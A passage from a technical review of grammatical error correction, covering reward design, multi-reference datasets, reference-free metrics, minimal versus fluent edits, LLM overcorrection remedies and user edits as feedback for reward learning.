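In practice, training does push models towards a few answers. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built puzzles and coding problems with many correct solutions and a program that identifies each solution. After one method of reinforcement learning, the number of Python problems that a small model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22. Much stronger models also repeated the same few solutions. On one set of map-colouring puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol was correct every time, but eight attempts at a puzzle gave only 1.16 different colourings on average.

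d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. A solution that the model already favours comes up more often during training, so it gets more reinforcement. Their remedy was to keep one example of each solution the model had found and to add likelihood training on all of them equally, which increased both variety and accuracy. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes a related remedy, which changes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model so that it discourages losing solutions the starting model could produce. Nobody in these studies trained models to correct prose, where it is much harder to check whether an answer is valid.

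Exact-match rewards are used for grammar correction, however. In *Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Chinese sentences with a reward of 2.1 for matching any listed correction. A change that matched none earned 0.1, whether it was a mistake or a valid correction missing from the list. Their formula gives 4 for leaving a correct sentence unchanged and −0.05 for leaving a faulty one unchanged.

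With the probabilities from the undercorrection example, doing nothing would earn 0.76 under this scheme. Making the change would earn 0.42 at a coverage of 0.3, and 0.78 at a coverage of 0.6. Recall rose during reinforcement learning, although the reward for doing nothing would be expected to lower it. It went from 46.2% to 47.0% on one test set and from 41.7% to 47.9% on another, and precision rose on both. Native speakers wrote these sentences, and their errors may have fewer valid corrections than learners' errors do. The condition describes an incentive, which the model may have little opportunity to respond to in a given training run.

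### Collecting more references

The most direct remedy is to collect more corrections of each sentence. For *YACLC*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2021) recruited 183 annotators and assigned ten to each of 32,124 sentences written by learners of Chinese. Annotators could revise a sentence in several ways, and they labelled each revision as a correction of grammar or an improvement in fluency. They produced 469,000 revisions, or 14.6 per sentence, of which about ten corrected grammar and four improved fluency.

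There may be fewer fluency revisions because the annotation procedure required at least one grammatical correction for any sentence the annotator considered faulty. This is more likely than Wang and colleagues' suggestion that a sentence has many grammatical corrections but only one native-sounding version, which the simplification data make hard to believe. The annotators often disagreed about which sentences were faulty, with an average kappa of 0.38.

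Fourteen revisions are much better than one, but by Choshen and Abend's estimates they would still leave about half the distribution uncovered. The dataset also shows little about which corrections are popular, because Wang and colleagues removed duplicates. If nine annotators write the same correction and a tenth writes a different one, the two corrections count equally. A developer who wants a model to learn how often annotators choose each correction needs to keep the duplicates.

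*MuCGEC* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) was a smaller project that put more of its effort into checking. Three annotators corrected each of 7,063 Chinese sentences and a senior annotator reviewed the results, which left an average of 2.3 references per sentence. This may be the better approach for a test set, since the first few references add the most coverage and one bad reference gives credit to every system that makes the same mistake.

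When a text has several references, the evaluator must also decide how to combine them. *A Formal Framework for Fluency-based Multi-Reference Evaluation in Grammatical Error Correction* (Klinger, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways. The choice can affect the score when, for example, a system's output is identical to one reference and has a similarity of 0.4 to another.

- Taking the best match gives the output a score of 1.
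- A simple average gives it 0.7, so a perfectly good correction loses marks because a second annotator had other ideas.
- A weighted average gives more weight to the closer reference and falls somewhere in between.
- Pooling the words and phrases of all references gives credit for any overlap, wherever it comes from.

Pooling the references can reward an ungrammatical sentence. If the references are "The dogs bark" and "The dog barks", the pool contains every word of "The dogs barks", though not the phrase "dogs barks". Taking the best match avoids this and fits the idea that any valid correction should get full marks. It is also the most forgiving method when one of the references is poor.

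A developer can turn a sentence with several references into several training examples and then use likelihood training on them. *Multi-Reference Training with Pseudo-References for Neural Translation and Text Generation* (2018) describes two ways to create the examples. The developer can use a different reference on each pass through the data or copy the sentence once for each reference.

Evidence is mixed on whether training on several corrections of the same sentence helps. *Focus Is What You Need For Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) reports that it raised recall but greatly reduced precision, and recommends keeping one correction per sentence. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JELV*, found a small benefit in English. They had four language models write extra corrections for the 38,692 sentences in the BEA-2019 training and development data. They then used a trained classifier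 to remove the corrections it classified as invalid, which cut the average in the training set from 11.5 per sentence to 3.9.

Retraining eight grammar systems on the filtered data raised a standard F0.5 score on CoNLL-2014 by 0.15 to 0.47 points out of 100. Gains on Zhan and colleagues' new measure were mostly larger, between 0.5 and 1.9 points. But that measure uses the same classifier that filtered the training data, so part of the gain may come from the systems learning what the classifier accepts. The Chinese and English results don't necessarily conflict. Extra references that reflect different ideas of what counts as an error will train a model to make more changes, and a test based on one of those ideas will count the extra changes as mistakes.

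### Scoring without references

Another option is to score the corrected sentence without references, usually with a model that estimates how natural it sounds and how close it is to the original. This removes the penalty for an unlisted correction but creates other problems. Östling, Gillholm and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction*, retell an example in which the metric SOME gave a very positive score for "correcting" the sentence "He is going school" to "He He He He He". They explain that SOME's developers had tuned it to human ratings, which put 98% of the weight on fluency.

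In a study of Swedish learners' sentences, GPT-3's output scored 0.69 on a reference-free metric, and a human's minimal corrections scored 0.68. But when a human annotator rated how well the writer's meaning was preserved on a four-point scale, GPT-3's output got 3.4, while people's fluent rewrites got 3.8 or 3.9.

Östling and colleagues prefer to have a person edit each system's output until it is right, and to measure how much editing it needed. This requires no stored answer, because the editor corrects each output directly. The output of Granska, an older rule-based system, needed changes amounting to 12.6% of its characters, GPT-3's needed 7.6% and the human rewrites needed about 3%. The five edited versions of a sentence were still rather different from one another, although the annotator considered them all perfect. The method is expensive, and its results depend on how readily the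 editor makes changes, but one annotator did nearly all the editing, which kept the standard the same for every system.

A cheaper approach is to train a judge on examples of good and bad corrections. Zhan and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether an individual edit is valid, using the decisions of a chain of three language models as training data. The chain agreed with human experts on 91% of edits, and the classifier agreed with them on 79%.

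Zhan and colleagues test each edit separately by placing it in a sentence that otherwise follows the reference, which assumes that edits are independent. If the draft is "The dog bark", the reference is "The dog barks" and a system writes "The dogs bark", placing the system's edit in the reference gives "The dogs barks". The judge will then reject an edit that was correct in the system's own sentence. Their definition of validity is also narrow. An edit has to improve the sentence, so swapping one good word for another counts as invalid.

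Judging the whole sentence avoids the first problem. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model called SURE on pairs of corrections of the same sentence, some minimal and some freely rewritten. They compared its ranking of 12 grammar correction systems with a human ranking. ERRANT, the usual tool for comparing edits with a reference, had a correlation of 0.39 with the human ranking. When two sets of fluent human rewrites were added, the correlation fell to −0.58, meaning ERRANT tended to reverse the human ranking. SURE's correlations were 0.93 without the rewrites and 0.98 with them.

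Ryu and colleagues took their training labels from three language models and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed. They showed 50 of those pairs to four people. At least three of the four people agreed on a winner in only 31 pairs, and the models had picked the same winner as the people in 24 of those. For the other 19 pairs, there may be no better correction. A reward model trained to choose a winner anyway will score one valid correction higher than another, and reinforcement learning will then favour it, much as an exact-match reward favours the most common correction.

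Labib and colleagues had judges compare each correction from their fine-tuned GPT-4o with the reference, and let them call the two equally valid. The judges did so in 38.15% of the 1,730 cases, preferred the model's correction in 35.61%, and preferred the reference in 26.24%.

The result depends partly on who was judging. The two language models agreed on 64% of the cases, and those verdicts were final. They preferred GPT-4o's version in nearly half of these and called only about a fifth a tie. Human experts judged the cases on which the models disagreed. They called more than two thirds of them a tie, and otherwise chose the reference slightly more often than GPT-4o's version. These were the harder cases, so the two groups of verdicts aren't directly comparable, but GPT-4o's lead over the reference comes entirely from the language models' verdicts. The finding that many unlisted corrections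 are valid is more reliable, because both the experts and the language models supported it.

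## Minimal edits and full rewrites

Valid corrections of the same sentence often differ mainly in how much they change. A minimal edit changes only what is clearly wrong, while a fluency edit also rewrites wording that is acceptable but unnatural. In *JFLEG*, a dataset of fluency corrections, Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017) show one learner's sentence corrected both ways:

- Learner: "they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it."
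- The minimal version: "They just create an impression so well that people are dragged to buy it."
- The fluent version: "They just create such a good impression that people are compelled to buy it."

The minimal version is grammatical, but few native speakers would write it. It fixes every error only if "dragged to buy it" is merely odd, in which case a minimal edit should leave the phrase alone. If the phrase is a wrong choice of word, even a minimal edit has to replace it, which makes the minimal version more like the full rewrite.

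Bryant and colleagues consider the line between minimal and fluent corrections very difficult to draw. In their example, a learner has left out "to" before "explain". The minimal correction adds it, and the fluent one also changes "explain" to "tell you about", because people normally tell someone about an experience rather than explain it. A teacher could reasonably call the choice of "explain" an error too.

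A sentence can also be fluent without being grammatical, and vice versa. In *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction*, Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues give "I don't like this book, it's really boring" as a sentence that sounds natural but breaks a rule, since a comma shouldn't join two full sentences. "Firstly, someone having any kind of disease belongs to his or her privacy" breaks no rule but barely makes sense.

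Napoles and colleagues labeled the edits in their data using a working definition based largely on size. A minimal edit fixes a grammatical or spelling error in one or two words, and a fluency edit reorders or rewrites a clause or changes more than two words in a row. Swapping "dragged" for "compelled" fits neither definition, because it changes one word to make the sentence sound more natural.

### The case for changing little

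A minimal edit is more likely than a full rewrite to keep the writer's meaning and voice. Sakaguchi and colleagues collected both kinds of correction for a learner's sentence saying that some family "may feel hurt" on finding out about a genetic disorder. One crowdworker's fluent version changed this to relatives being "concerned about the family's reputation" and added the insulting phrase "familial genetic defectiveness". An expert's minimal version did little more than change "family" to "families" and add a missing "a".

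Small edits also show what was wrong. A learner who sees "have went" become "have gone" knows which form to study, but a learner who gets a rewritten sentence has to work out which changes fixed mistakes and which only improved the style. Training a model on the rewrite raises the same problem. Sakaguchi and colleagues accept that rewrites don't give this feedback directly, although software can recover some of it by comparing the two versions.

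Minimal edits are also more predictable. When two experts made minimal edits to the same sentence, they produced identical results 39% of the time, compared with 15% for fluency edits. But in half of the minimal-edit matches, neither expert had changed anything.

### The case for rewriting

Sakaguchi and colleagues argued in 2016 that grammar correction should aim for text that sounds native. One of their examples is "From this scope, social media has shorten our distance." Correcting the verb gives "shortened our distance", which is grammatical but still sounds foreign. They prefer "From this perspective, social media has shortened the distance between us."

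To test whether readers agree, they collected eight new corrections of each sentence in the CoNLL-2014 test set. A group of three experts and a group of 14 crowdworkers each supplied two sets of minimal edits and two sets of fluency edits. The instruction for minimal edits was "Make the smallest number of changes so that each sentence is grammatical." The instruction for fluency edits was to make whatever changes were needed for the sentence to look as if a native speaker wrote it.

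Other crowdworkers then ranked the corrections of 300 sentences, along with each original sentence and one of its official CoNLL-2014 corrections. Their instructions were to rank a version lower if it changed the meaning. The annotators who made the official corrections had also labelled each error by type.

| Version | Changes per sentence | Two annotators wrote the same sentence | Ranking score |
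|---|---|---|---|
| Expert fluency | about 4 | 15% | 1.16 |
| Non-expert fluency | about 7 | 6% | 0.98 |
| Official, with error labels | between 2 and 4 | 19% | 0.54 |
| Expert minimal | about 2 | 39% | 0.27 |
| Non-expert minimal | about 2 | 22% | −0.02 |
| Original | 0 | | −2.93 |

The two kinds of fluency rewrite were statistically tied, and both clearly beat all the lighter corrections. But even the worst minimal correction improved on the original by far more than the fluency rewrites improved on the minimal corrections. Some minimal corrections also left errors in place (one crowdworker kept "Some family may feel hurt"), so part of the preference for rewrites may be a preference for error-free sentences. Readers judged the versions, and nobody asked the learners which one they would have wanted.

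Other judges have shown the same preference. In *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024) had three native speakers rank 15 versions of sentences from the same essays. These included one expert minimal set and one expert fluency set from the 2016 study, and the output of 12 correction systems. The fluency set ranked first, GPT-3.5 second and the minimal set fifth.

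In a separate round, the same three people judged whether each individual edit improved the text and whether it fixed an error. The fluency set and GPT-3.5 again came first and second, and the minimal set was again fifth, although judging edits individually might be expected to favour lighter corrections.

M2, the F0.5 scorer used at CoNLL-2014, handles fluent rewrites badly, as ERRANT did in the previous section. Its correlation with the edit-by-edit human ranking fell from 0.79 to −0.24 when Kobayashi and colleagues added GPT-3.5 and the human fluency rewrites to the 12 systems. Adding 14 more references, three of them fluent rewrites, raised it only to −0.15.

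To test whether fluent references give better rankings, Sakaguchi and colleagues scored 12 older systems with four metrics and seven sets of references, then compared each of the 28 resulting rankings with an expert ranking. The best match came from GLEU, a metric that raises a system's score for words and phrases shared with the reference and lowers it for wording that the system should have changed. GLEU's rank correlation was 0.82 with two expert fluency references and 0.63 with the official references.

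Two expert minimal references did nearly as well as the fluent ones, at 0.79, and with M2 they were slightly ahead (0.78 against 0.76). Even the best combination ranked AMU, the experts' favourite system, fourth. The experiment is good evidence that people prefer fluent sentences, but much weaker evidence that fluent references are needed to rank systems.

### What people did when asked for fluency

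For the follow-up, JFLEG, Napoles and colleagues had crowdworkers write four corrections for each of 1,511 sentences from learners' English exams. They asked workers to make the text sound natural to a native speaker and to fix awkward phrases. They also told workers "your edits must be conservative" and asked them to keep the original words and structure as far as possible.

The average edit distance was 13 characters. It was 6 in NUCLE and in FCE, a corpus of exam essays; 4 in Lang-8, which comes from a language-learning website; and 3 in AESW, a collection of edited scientific papers. Napoles and colleagues count NUCLE and FCE as minimal-edit corpora because their annotators had to fit each change to an error code. Lang-8 and AESW had no such restriction, yet they had the smallest distances, so freedom to rewrite doesn't by itself lead to heavy editing.

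JFLEG's texts also needed more work. Annotators changed 86% of its sentences, compared with 38% in NUCLE. If the average edit sizes count unchanged sentences as zero, annotators changed about 15 characters per edited sentence in JFLEG and 16 in NUCLE, and the apparent difference in editing style disappears.

A closer look at 100 corrections supports the same conclusion. Of these, 69% contained a minimal edit, 25% a fluency edit and 17% both, so about half had only minimal edits. Even among awkward sentences, only 38% received a fluency edit. After correction, 23% of the sentences were still awkward, while only 10% still had a grammatical error. The workers seem to have followed the word "conservative" at least as closely as "natural".

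The new references changed how systems compared. AMU, which its developers had tuned to M2, had the best M2 score of four systems on CoNLL-2014 (49.5) and the worst on JFLEG (43.2). CAMB16, a neural system, was third on CoNLL-2014, but human judges ranked it first on JFLEG. The essays and the writers' level also changed, so fluency isn't the only possible reason the rankings changed.

### Why some annotators change more

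Several things could push an annotator towards small edits or large ones, and researchers have measured only some of them.

| Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Measured on the same sentences: about 2 changes under the minimal instruction, 4 to 7 under the fluency one |
| Expertise | Partly measured: no clear difference in the number of minimal edits, but non-experts made nearly twice as many changes in fluency edits |
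| Error labels | Not isolated |
| Effort | JFLEG workers found sentences harder when the corrections were longer, but nobody tested whether effort limits editing |
| Pay | Not measured in any of these studies |

The comparison of experts with non-experts is hard to interpret because the two groups differed in supervision as well as in knowledge of English. The experts were the researchers themselves, and a second expert checked every correction for changes of meaning. The non-experts were paid crowdworkers whose corrections got no such check after a screening test. Either difference could explain why the experts edited with more restraint.

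Sakaguchi and colleagues believe that error labels push annotators towards small edits. This is plausible because, when annotators must choose a label for every change, "wrong verb tense" is quick to enter, but a rewritten clause may involve several overlapping errors and so be harder to label. Bryant and colleagues add that the available labels might steer an annotator towards a particular correction.

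However, the 2016 figures don't support the idea very well. The official corrections, which have labels, contain more changes than the new minimal edits, whose annotators followed similar instructions but didn't add labels. This comparison isn't a fair test either, because different people made the two sets of corrections and annotators' habits vary so much. A fair test would have the same annotators correct comparable texts with and without labels.

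Crowdworkers produced the heaviest rewrites in the 2016 study, even though a worker paid per task earns more per hour by stopping at the first acceptable version. Pay and effort may therefore have less influence on how much people rewrite than one would guess.

Of the things that affect how much annotators edit, instructions are the easiest for a developer to control. Bryant and colleagues recommend that guidelines make clear how far annotators should edit. This matters more for model-written drafts, which seldom contain grammatical errors, because annotators told to "fix only what is wrong" could change nothing or could change every sentence they find dull.

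### How far a rewrite can go

Those who favour rewriting still want the meaning to stay the same, but the most awkward sentences, which need rewriting most, are also the ones whose meaning is least certain. One learner in JFLEG, writing about the World Cup, wrote "as many conch wanna term work". A human editor took this to mean "many coaches wanted teamwork". Any minimal edit that repaired the phrase would have required the same guess.

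Systems infer a learner's meaning less accurately. Another learner wrote "First, advertissment make me to buy some thing unplanly", and CAMB16 turned it into "First, please let me buy something bad." The result is fluent but has little to do with the original. CAMB16 was the judges' favourite of the four systems, but it changed the meaning of 15 of the 100 sentences that Napoles and colleagues examined.

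Checking edits one at a time can miss changes in meaning. In an example from Kobayashi and colleagues, a learner asks whether someone with a disease should "keep it a secret of infrom their relatives". One system wrote "keep it a secret or inform their relatives". Another wrote "keep it a secret from their relatives", which removes one of the two choices. The two outputs tied for first place when annotators judged the edits, but the second dropped to last place when they judged whole sentences.

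Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Reference-less Measure of Faithfulness for Grammatical Error Correction*, proposed an automatic check called USim. It represents the original and corrected sentences as graphs of who does what to whom, with each link labeled by role, such as participant or main action. It then aligns the words of the two sentences and looks for links that have the same label and connect to matching parts.

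Recall (R) is the share of the original's links that have a match in the correction, and precision (P) is the share of the correction's links that have a match in the original. USim weights them equally, as 2PR / (P + R). If all 7 of the original's links have a match and the correction has 9 links, recall is 1, precision is 7/9 and USim is 0.875.

When trained annotators drew the graphs, valid corrections scored 0.84 against their originals. Two annotators who independently drew graphs of the same original scored about the same (0.83), so correcting the grammar had almost no effect on the score. With graphs from an automatic parser, JFLEG's human corrections scored between 0.72 and 0.78, while five deliberately half-trained systems scored between 0.19 and 0.39.

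USim can score a larger edit higher than a smaller one, so it doesn't just measure edit distance. One learner wrote that a good student must "work hard to get the iede". The human correction, which changed this to "get the idea" and reworded other parts of the sentence, scored 0.71. A system's correction that changed only the ending, to "get on", scored 0.33.

The measure can miss serious errors, though, because it compares structure and not the meaning of individual words. "Fix the bathroom tap" and "fix the kitchen tap" have the same structure, so the most important change in the landlord example would leave the score at 1. So would changing "increase" to "decrease", or 5 milligrams to 50. The half-trained systems deleted whole phrases, so they didn't test how the measure handles this kind of error.

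Parser mistakes can also lower the USim score when the meaning hasn't changed, because fixing a misspelt word or adding a missing verb can alter the parser's graph. USim is therefore useful for finding rewrites that have lost part of the original, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the rewrite kept the facts.

### Overcorrection by language models

Overcorrection means changing text that needed no change. Language models are prone to it in grammar correction because their training makes them good at producing fluent text, and simply asking them to fix the errors does little to prevent it. Recent work has tried four main remedies, and most of it measures success by F0.5 on BEA-2019, whose reference corrections mostly make minimal edits.

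#### Fine-tuning on sentences that need no change

Older systems corrected too little, so their developers often removed error-free sentences from the training data. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, found that these sentences should be kept when training large language models. When they trained Google's Gemma 2 model on faulty sentences alone, its precision on development data was 60.7 out of 100. Including the error-free sentences raised precision to 69.0, while recall fell by less than two points.

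They then split the last stage of training in two. The first part used only faulty sentences with their corrections, and the second used only correct sentences, which the model had to copy unchanged. How much the second part affects the model depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At their best setting, precision was 73.5 and recall was 50.1. A learning rate about two thirds higher raised precision to 78.9 but lowered recall to 31.8, because the model had mostly learned to leave text unchanged.

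#### Keeping the edits that recur

Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, avoid training. They sample eight corrections of a sentence from one model, count how often each edit appears, and apply only the edits whose count reaches a threshold. The idea is that a missing article has one obvious fix, which will appear in most samples, whereas stylistic rewrites will differ between samples.

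The best threshold depends on what the references are like. On web text with few errors, only edits found in all eight samples were worth keeping. On JFLEG, the best threshold for the three general-purpose models was between one and three.

Voting also removes good edits that have many alternatives. Suppose the method were applied to the ten human versions of the nutshell sentence, with a threshold of seven. It would change "the nutshell" to "a nutshell", because eight annotators did so. It would leave "have the obligation" alone, because the six annotators who changed it chose three different replacements, and none of these reached seven votes.

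#### Putting more sentences in each prompt

In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) gave models detailed instructions and submitted many unrelated sentences at once. As the batch grew from one sentence to 120, the share of sentences left unchanged rose from 34% to 51% for Google's Gemini 3.1-Pro and from 44% to 81% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

They conjecture, but didn't test, that a model has a limited amount of attention to divide among the words in its prompt, so in a long prompt it responds only to the most obvious errors. The effect on the score was modest for the strongest models, because lower recall largely cancelled the gain in precision. An automatic measure of fluency fell as the batches grew.

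Most of the improvement for these models therefore probably came from the prompts. The best prompt had been revised step by step with the help of another language model, and each revision was kept only if it raised F0.5 on the development data. A prompt chosen this way will reflect the reference annotators' habits as well as the rules of grammar.

#### Overcorrecting first and repairing afterwards

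Park, Do and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, use overcorrection as a source of possible corrections. They told GPT-3.5 to find as many errors as it could, then trained T5, a smaller model, to produce a better version from the original and the overcorrected text. Each sentence had two training targets. The first was the human reference, and the second kept only the GPT-3.5 changes that matched the reference, with the original wording everywhere else.

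Restoring the original wording can bring errors back. For example, the sentence "I have interest to learn Spanish" might have the reference "I am interested in learning Spanish". If GPT-3.5 writes "I have an interest in learning Spanish", only its change to "in learning" matches the reference. The restored target would then be "I have interest in learning Spanish", without the "an" that GPT-3.5 had correctly added. Training on the human reference as well should limit the effect of such errors.

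The scores below are from the BEA-2019 test set, out of 100. Arrows show the change from the same model's plain or overcorrected output.

| Remedy | Model | Precision | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, with correct sentences last | Gemma 2 (27B) | 82.3 | 78.7 |
| Voting over eight samples | Qwen3-8B | 54.8 → 73.8 | 56.3 → 68.7 |
| Detailed prompt and batches of 15 | Gemini 3.1-Pro | 53.3 → 82.3 | 56.5 → 78.3 |
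| Overcorrection, then repair | GPT-3.5, then T5 | 51.9 → 78.0 | 54.6 → 75.7 |

Voting lowered Qwen3-8B's recall by nine points. The repair method lowered it by less than two, which makes it the most attractive of the four when missed errors matter. A good prompt now does almost as well as the best fine-tuned model, so a developer who only wants minimal edits may not need to train anything.

### Were the overcorrections wrong?

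These scores count a change as an overcorrection if it isn't in the references, whether or not the text needed it. In an example from Goto and colleagues, a learner wrote "when the semester start", and the model corrected "start" to "starts", as the reference did. The model also changed "can not" to "can't", "beach" to "the beach" and "travelling" to the American "traveling", and added some irrelevant text at the end. Only the irrelevant text is plainly a fault, but the other three changes also lowered precision. At a threshold of seven, voting removed every change except "starts".

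Staruch and colleagues found stronger evidence by accident when they asked another model, Llama 3 70B, to fix only the spacing in human-corrected sentences. It also changed the wording in 6% to 8% of cases. In a manual check of 284 such cases from each of three datasets, 72% to 81% of the changes fixed errors that the human annotators had left in, and 10% to 13% were mistakes. Changes the model made against instructions probably concern the most glaring errors, though, so its ordinary rewrites may well be right less often.

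The human rankings also suggest that much of the extra editing is acceptable. GPT-3.5 came second when Kobayashi and colleagues had annotators judge each edit, which would be very unlikely if most of its changes were bad. The annotators didn't agree closely about edits (a kappa of 0.28), but they agreed more when judging whole sentences, and the ranking was nearly the same.

Some overcorrections are still wrong. In the Swedish study described earlier, GPT-3's output preserved the writer's meaning less well than people's fluent rewrites did. Changing the meaning is a worse fault than using an unnecessary synonym, but F0.5 does not distinguish between them.

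After their classifier accepts the valid edits, Zhan and colleagues divide the rest into changes to faulty text and changes to text that was already correct, which they treat as the true overcorrections. A bad edit normally has a penalty of 1, and they adjust the penalty for overcorrections until the scores agree best with human judgments.

The penalty for needless changes that worked best for ranking systems over the whole dataset was always below 0.2, which would suggest that readers hardly minded such changes. But when the penalty was fitted separately to essays on genetics and on social media, the best value ranged from 0 to 1.81. There is too little data to say how large the penalty should be.

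Staruch and colleagues acknowledge that achieving the highest F0.5 might be considered overfitting to one test set, but reply that users often want a particular style of correction. This defence is fair for a tool that gives feedback to learners. But a developer who wants corrected text that people would be happy to send needs to know how many of the suppressed changes would have improved it. Neither the voting study nor the batching study had people judge the discarded edits. Park and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 50 repaired outputs, which averaged above 4.7 out of 5 for grammar, fluency and meaning, but the overcorrected versions might also have scored highly.

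## What a correction tells a model that a comparison does not

Suppose the user who wanted a message about the kitchen tap sees two drafts, "Please fix the bathroom tap as soon as possible" and "Hi! Could you fix the kitchen tap when you get a chance?", and picks the second. The reason could be the right room, the polite phrasing, the greeting or the relaxed deadline, and a reward model trained on this choice might learn to favour all four. If the user instead changes "bathroom" to "kitchen" in the first draft, it is much clearer that the room was the problem.

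The edit shows that the fault is in the fourth word and supplies a replacement. A choice between two drafts carries at most one bit of information. Replacing one of nine words with one of, say, 10,000 others can carry up to about 16 bits, although some of that information only concerns where this user's tap is.

An edit can also produce an output that the model would hardly ever write. If the model answers a question correctly once in a thousand attempts, a pair of its answers will include a correct one about 0.2% of the time. The rest of the time, an annotator comparing them can only choose the less bad answer, while an editor who knows the right answer can write it in.

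An edit can still leave some of the editor's reasons unclear. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, describe the same problem in robotics, where a person who pushes a robot onto a different path changes many features of its movement at once. They keep the robot's motion fixed and let people move objects in the scene, so that the moved object is the only possible explanation for the correction. Few people isolate a single change like this when they edit text. The second editor in the tap example made seven word changes at once, and a developer has to work out which of them belong together.

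Comparisons leave more room than corrections for judgments based on irrelevant reasons. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models tried to improve flawed responses, with or without feedback on what was wrong. With feedback, a larger share of the improvements concerned content, such as facts and logic, and a smaller share concerned style. A language model that compared whole responses failed to recognise this difference and favoured stylistic changes. People may judge differently, but their choice of response alone wouldn't show whether they had.

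### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe comparisons, corrections and several other kinds of feedback with one formula. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice c* from a set of options C, and assume that people are more likely to choose options with a higher reward:

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c))), where the sum runs over every option c in C

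The learner estimates the reward function r, which gives the value of each possible output to the person. The grounding function ψ maps each option to the output it stands for. β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when β is very high, they nearly always pick the best option.

Jeon and colleagues write about robots, so their outputs are paths of movement.

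| Feedback | Options | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths shown | The chosen path |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The demonstrated path |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
| Improvement | The robot's path and the person's improved path | The chosen path |

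A text edit resembles both an improvement and a correction. If we treat it as an improvement, we can conclude only that the edited output is better than the draft. Treating it as a correction implies that the edited output is better than everything else the editor could have written, a much stronger conclusion that is often false.

Suppose the draft has a quality of 2, a light edit 5 and a full rewrite 7. If β is 1 and the only options are the draft and the light edit, the editor chooses the light edit with probability e⁵ / (e² + e⁵), or 0.95. If the rewrite is also an option, the probability falls to 0.12. So if the editor makes the light edit without considering the rewrite, a learner that counts the rewrite among the options will underestimate its quality. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner can get the option set wrong when it is implicit. A comparison avoids this risk because both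 options are on the screen.

The option set also limits what a correction can reveal. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to cross a room with a rug. Correcting the robot's path shows how the person feels about the rug, but not whether the robot should reach its goal, because every available correction ends there. Similarly, if every edit a user would consider is still an email to the landlord, the edit can't show that the user would have preferred a script for a phone call.

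### When editing takes effort

The formula can allow for the fact that editing is work. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an editor chooses the version z that maximises

quality(z) − λ × distance(y, z)

Here y is the draft, distance is the edit distance, and λ is the editor's penalty for each change. The light edit has a distance of 2 from the draft, and the rewrite has a distance of 10.

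| Version | Quality | Distance | Value at λ = 0.5 | Value at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged draft | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Light edit | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Rewrite | 7 | 10 | 2 | 6 |

The editor makes the light edit at λ = 0.5 and the full rewrite at λ = 0.1, with the same opinion of all three versions. The switch comes at λ = 0.25. Above λ = 1.5, the editor sends the draft unchanged, despite thinking the rewrite would be 5 points better. An editor may therefore leave text unchanged without endorsing it, because changing it isn't worth the effort.

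With this cost in the formula, the probability of the light edit at λ = 0.5 rises from 0.12 to 0.79, so a learner who sees it no longer has to conclude that the rewrite is bad. If the editor really does choose the best value, then for any other version z

quality(z) ≤ quality(y') + λ × (distance(y, z) − distance(y, y'))

At λ = 0.5, the limit on the rewrite is 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 9, so the light edit rules out only a rewrite more than 4 points better. If an editor with λ = 0.1 had stopped at the light edit, the limit would be 5.8. The same edit is much stronger evidence about the rest of the text when it comes from someone who finds editing easy, but an ordinary log doesn't record how busy the user was.

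The effort of editing also makes the changes more informative. An editor with a λ of 0.5 who makes two changes must expect them to add at least 1 point of quality, or they wouldn't be worth making. A comparison shows which output is better but not by how much. CH-Wang and colleagues mention that they couldn't estimate how much a revision improves an answer without asking a judge. In principle, the editor's effort gives a minimum for the improvement they expected, but only if the developer knows λ.

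CIPHER, a system built by Gao and colleagues, treats a small edit as approval. It uses a language model to describe a user's preferences in words, then writes new drafts to suit them. If the user's edit is below a set distance, CIPHER stores the description it has just used as the right one. That was reasonable in their experiments, where GPT-4 played the user and typing took it no effort. When asked to edit responses directly, GPT-4 changed even those that already satisfied the preference, so Gao and colleagues added a first step in which it decided whether any edit was needed. A tired human is more likely to leave a response unchanged when it doesn't satisfy the preference.

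### Anchoring to the draft

People also keep parts of a draft that would be easy to change. Anchoring pulls their judgment towards the first version they see, so an edited output tends to keep the draft's structure, framing and omissions. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) mentions both problems in a review of earlier work. Poor machine translations can take more effort to repair than to replace, yet editors may still make only light changes.

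Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, had six cancer doctors reply to questions from imaginary patients. The doctors first wrote their own replies, and later edited GPT-4's drafts until the drafts were fit to send. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited replies 160.

The edited replies also covered a mix of topics that differed significantly from that of the doctors' own replies, but not from that of GPT-4's drafts. The drafts contained more general education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies, and were less likely to tell patients to come in for an examination.

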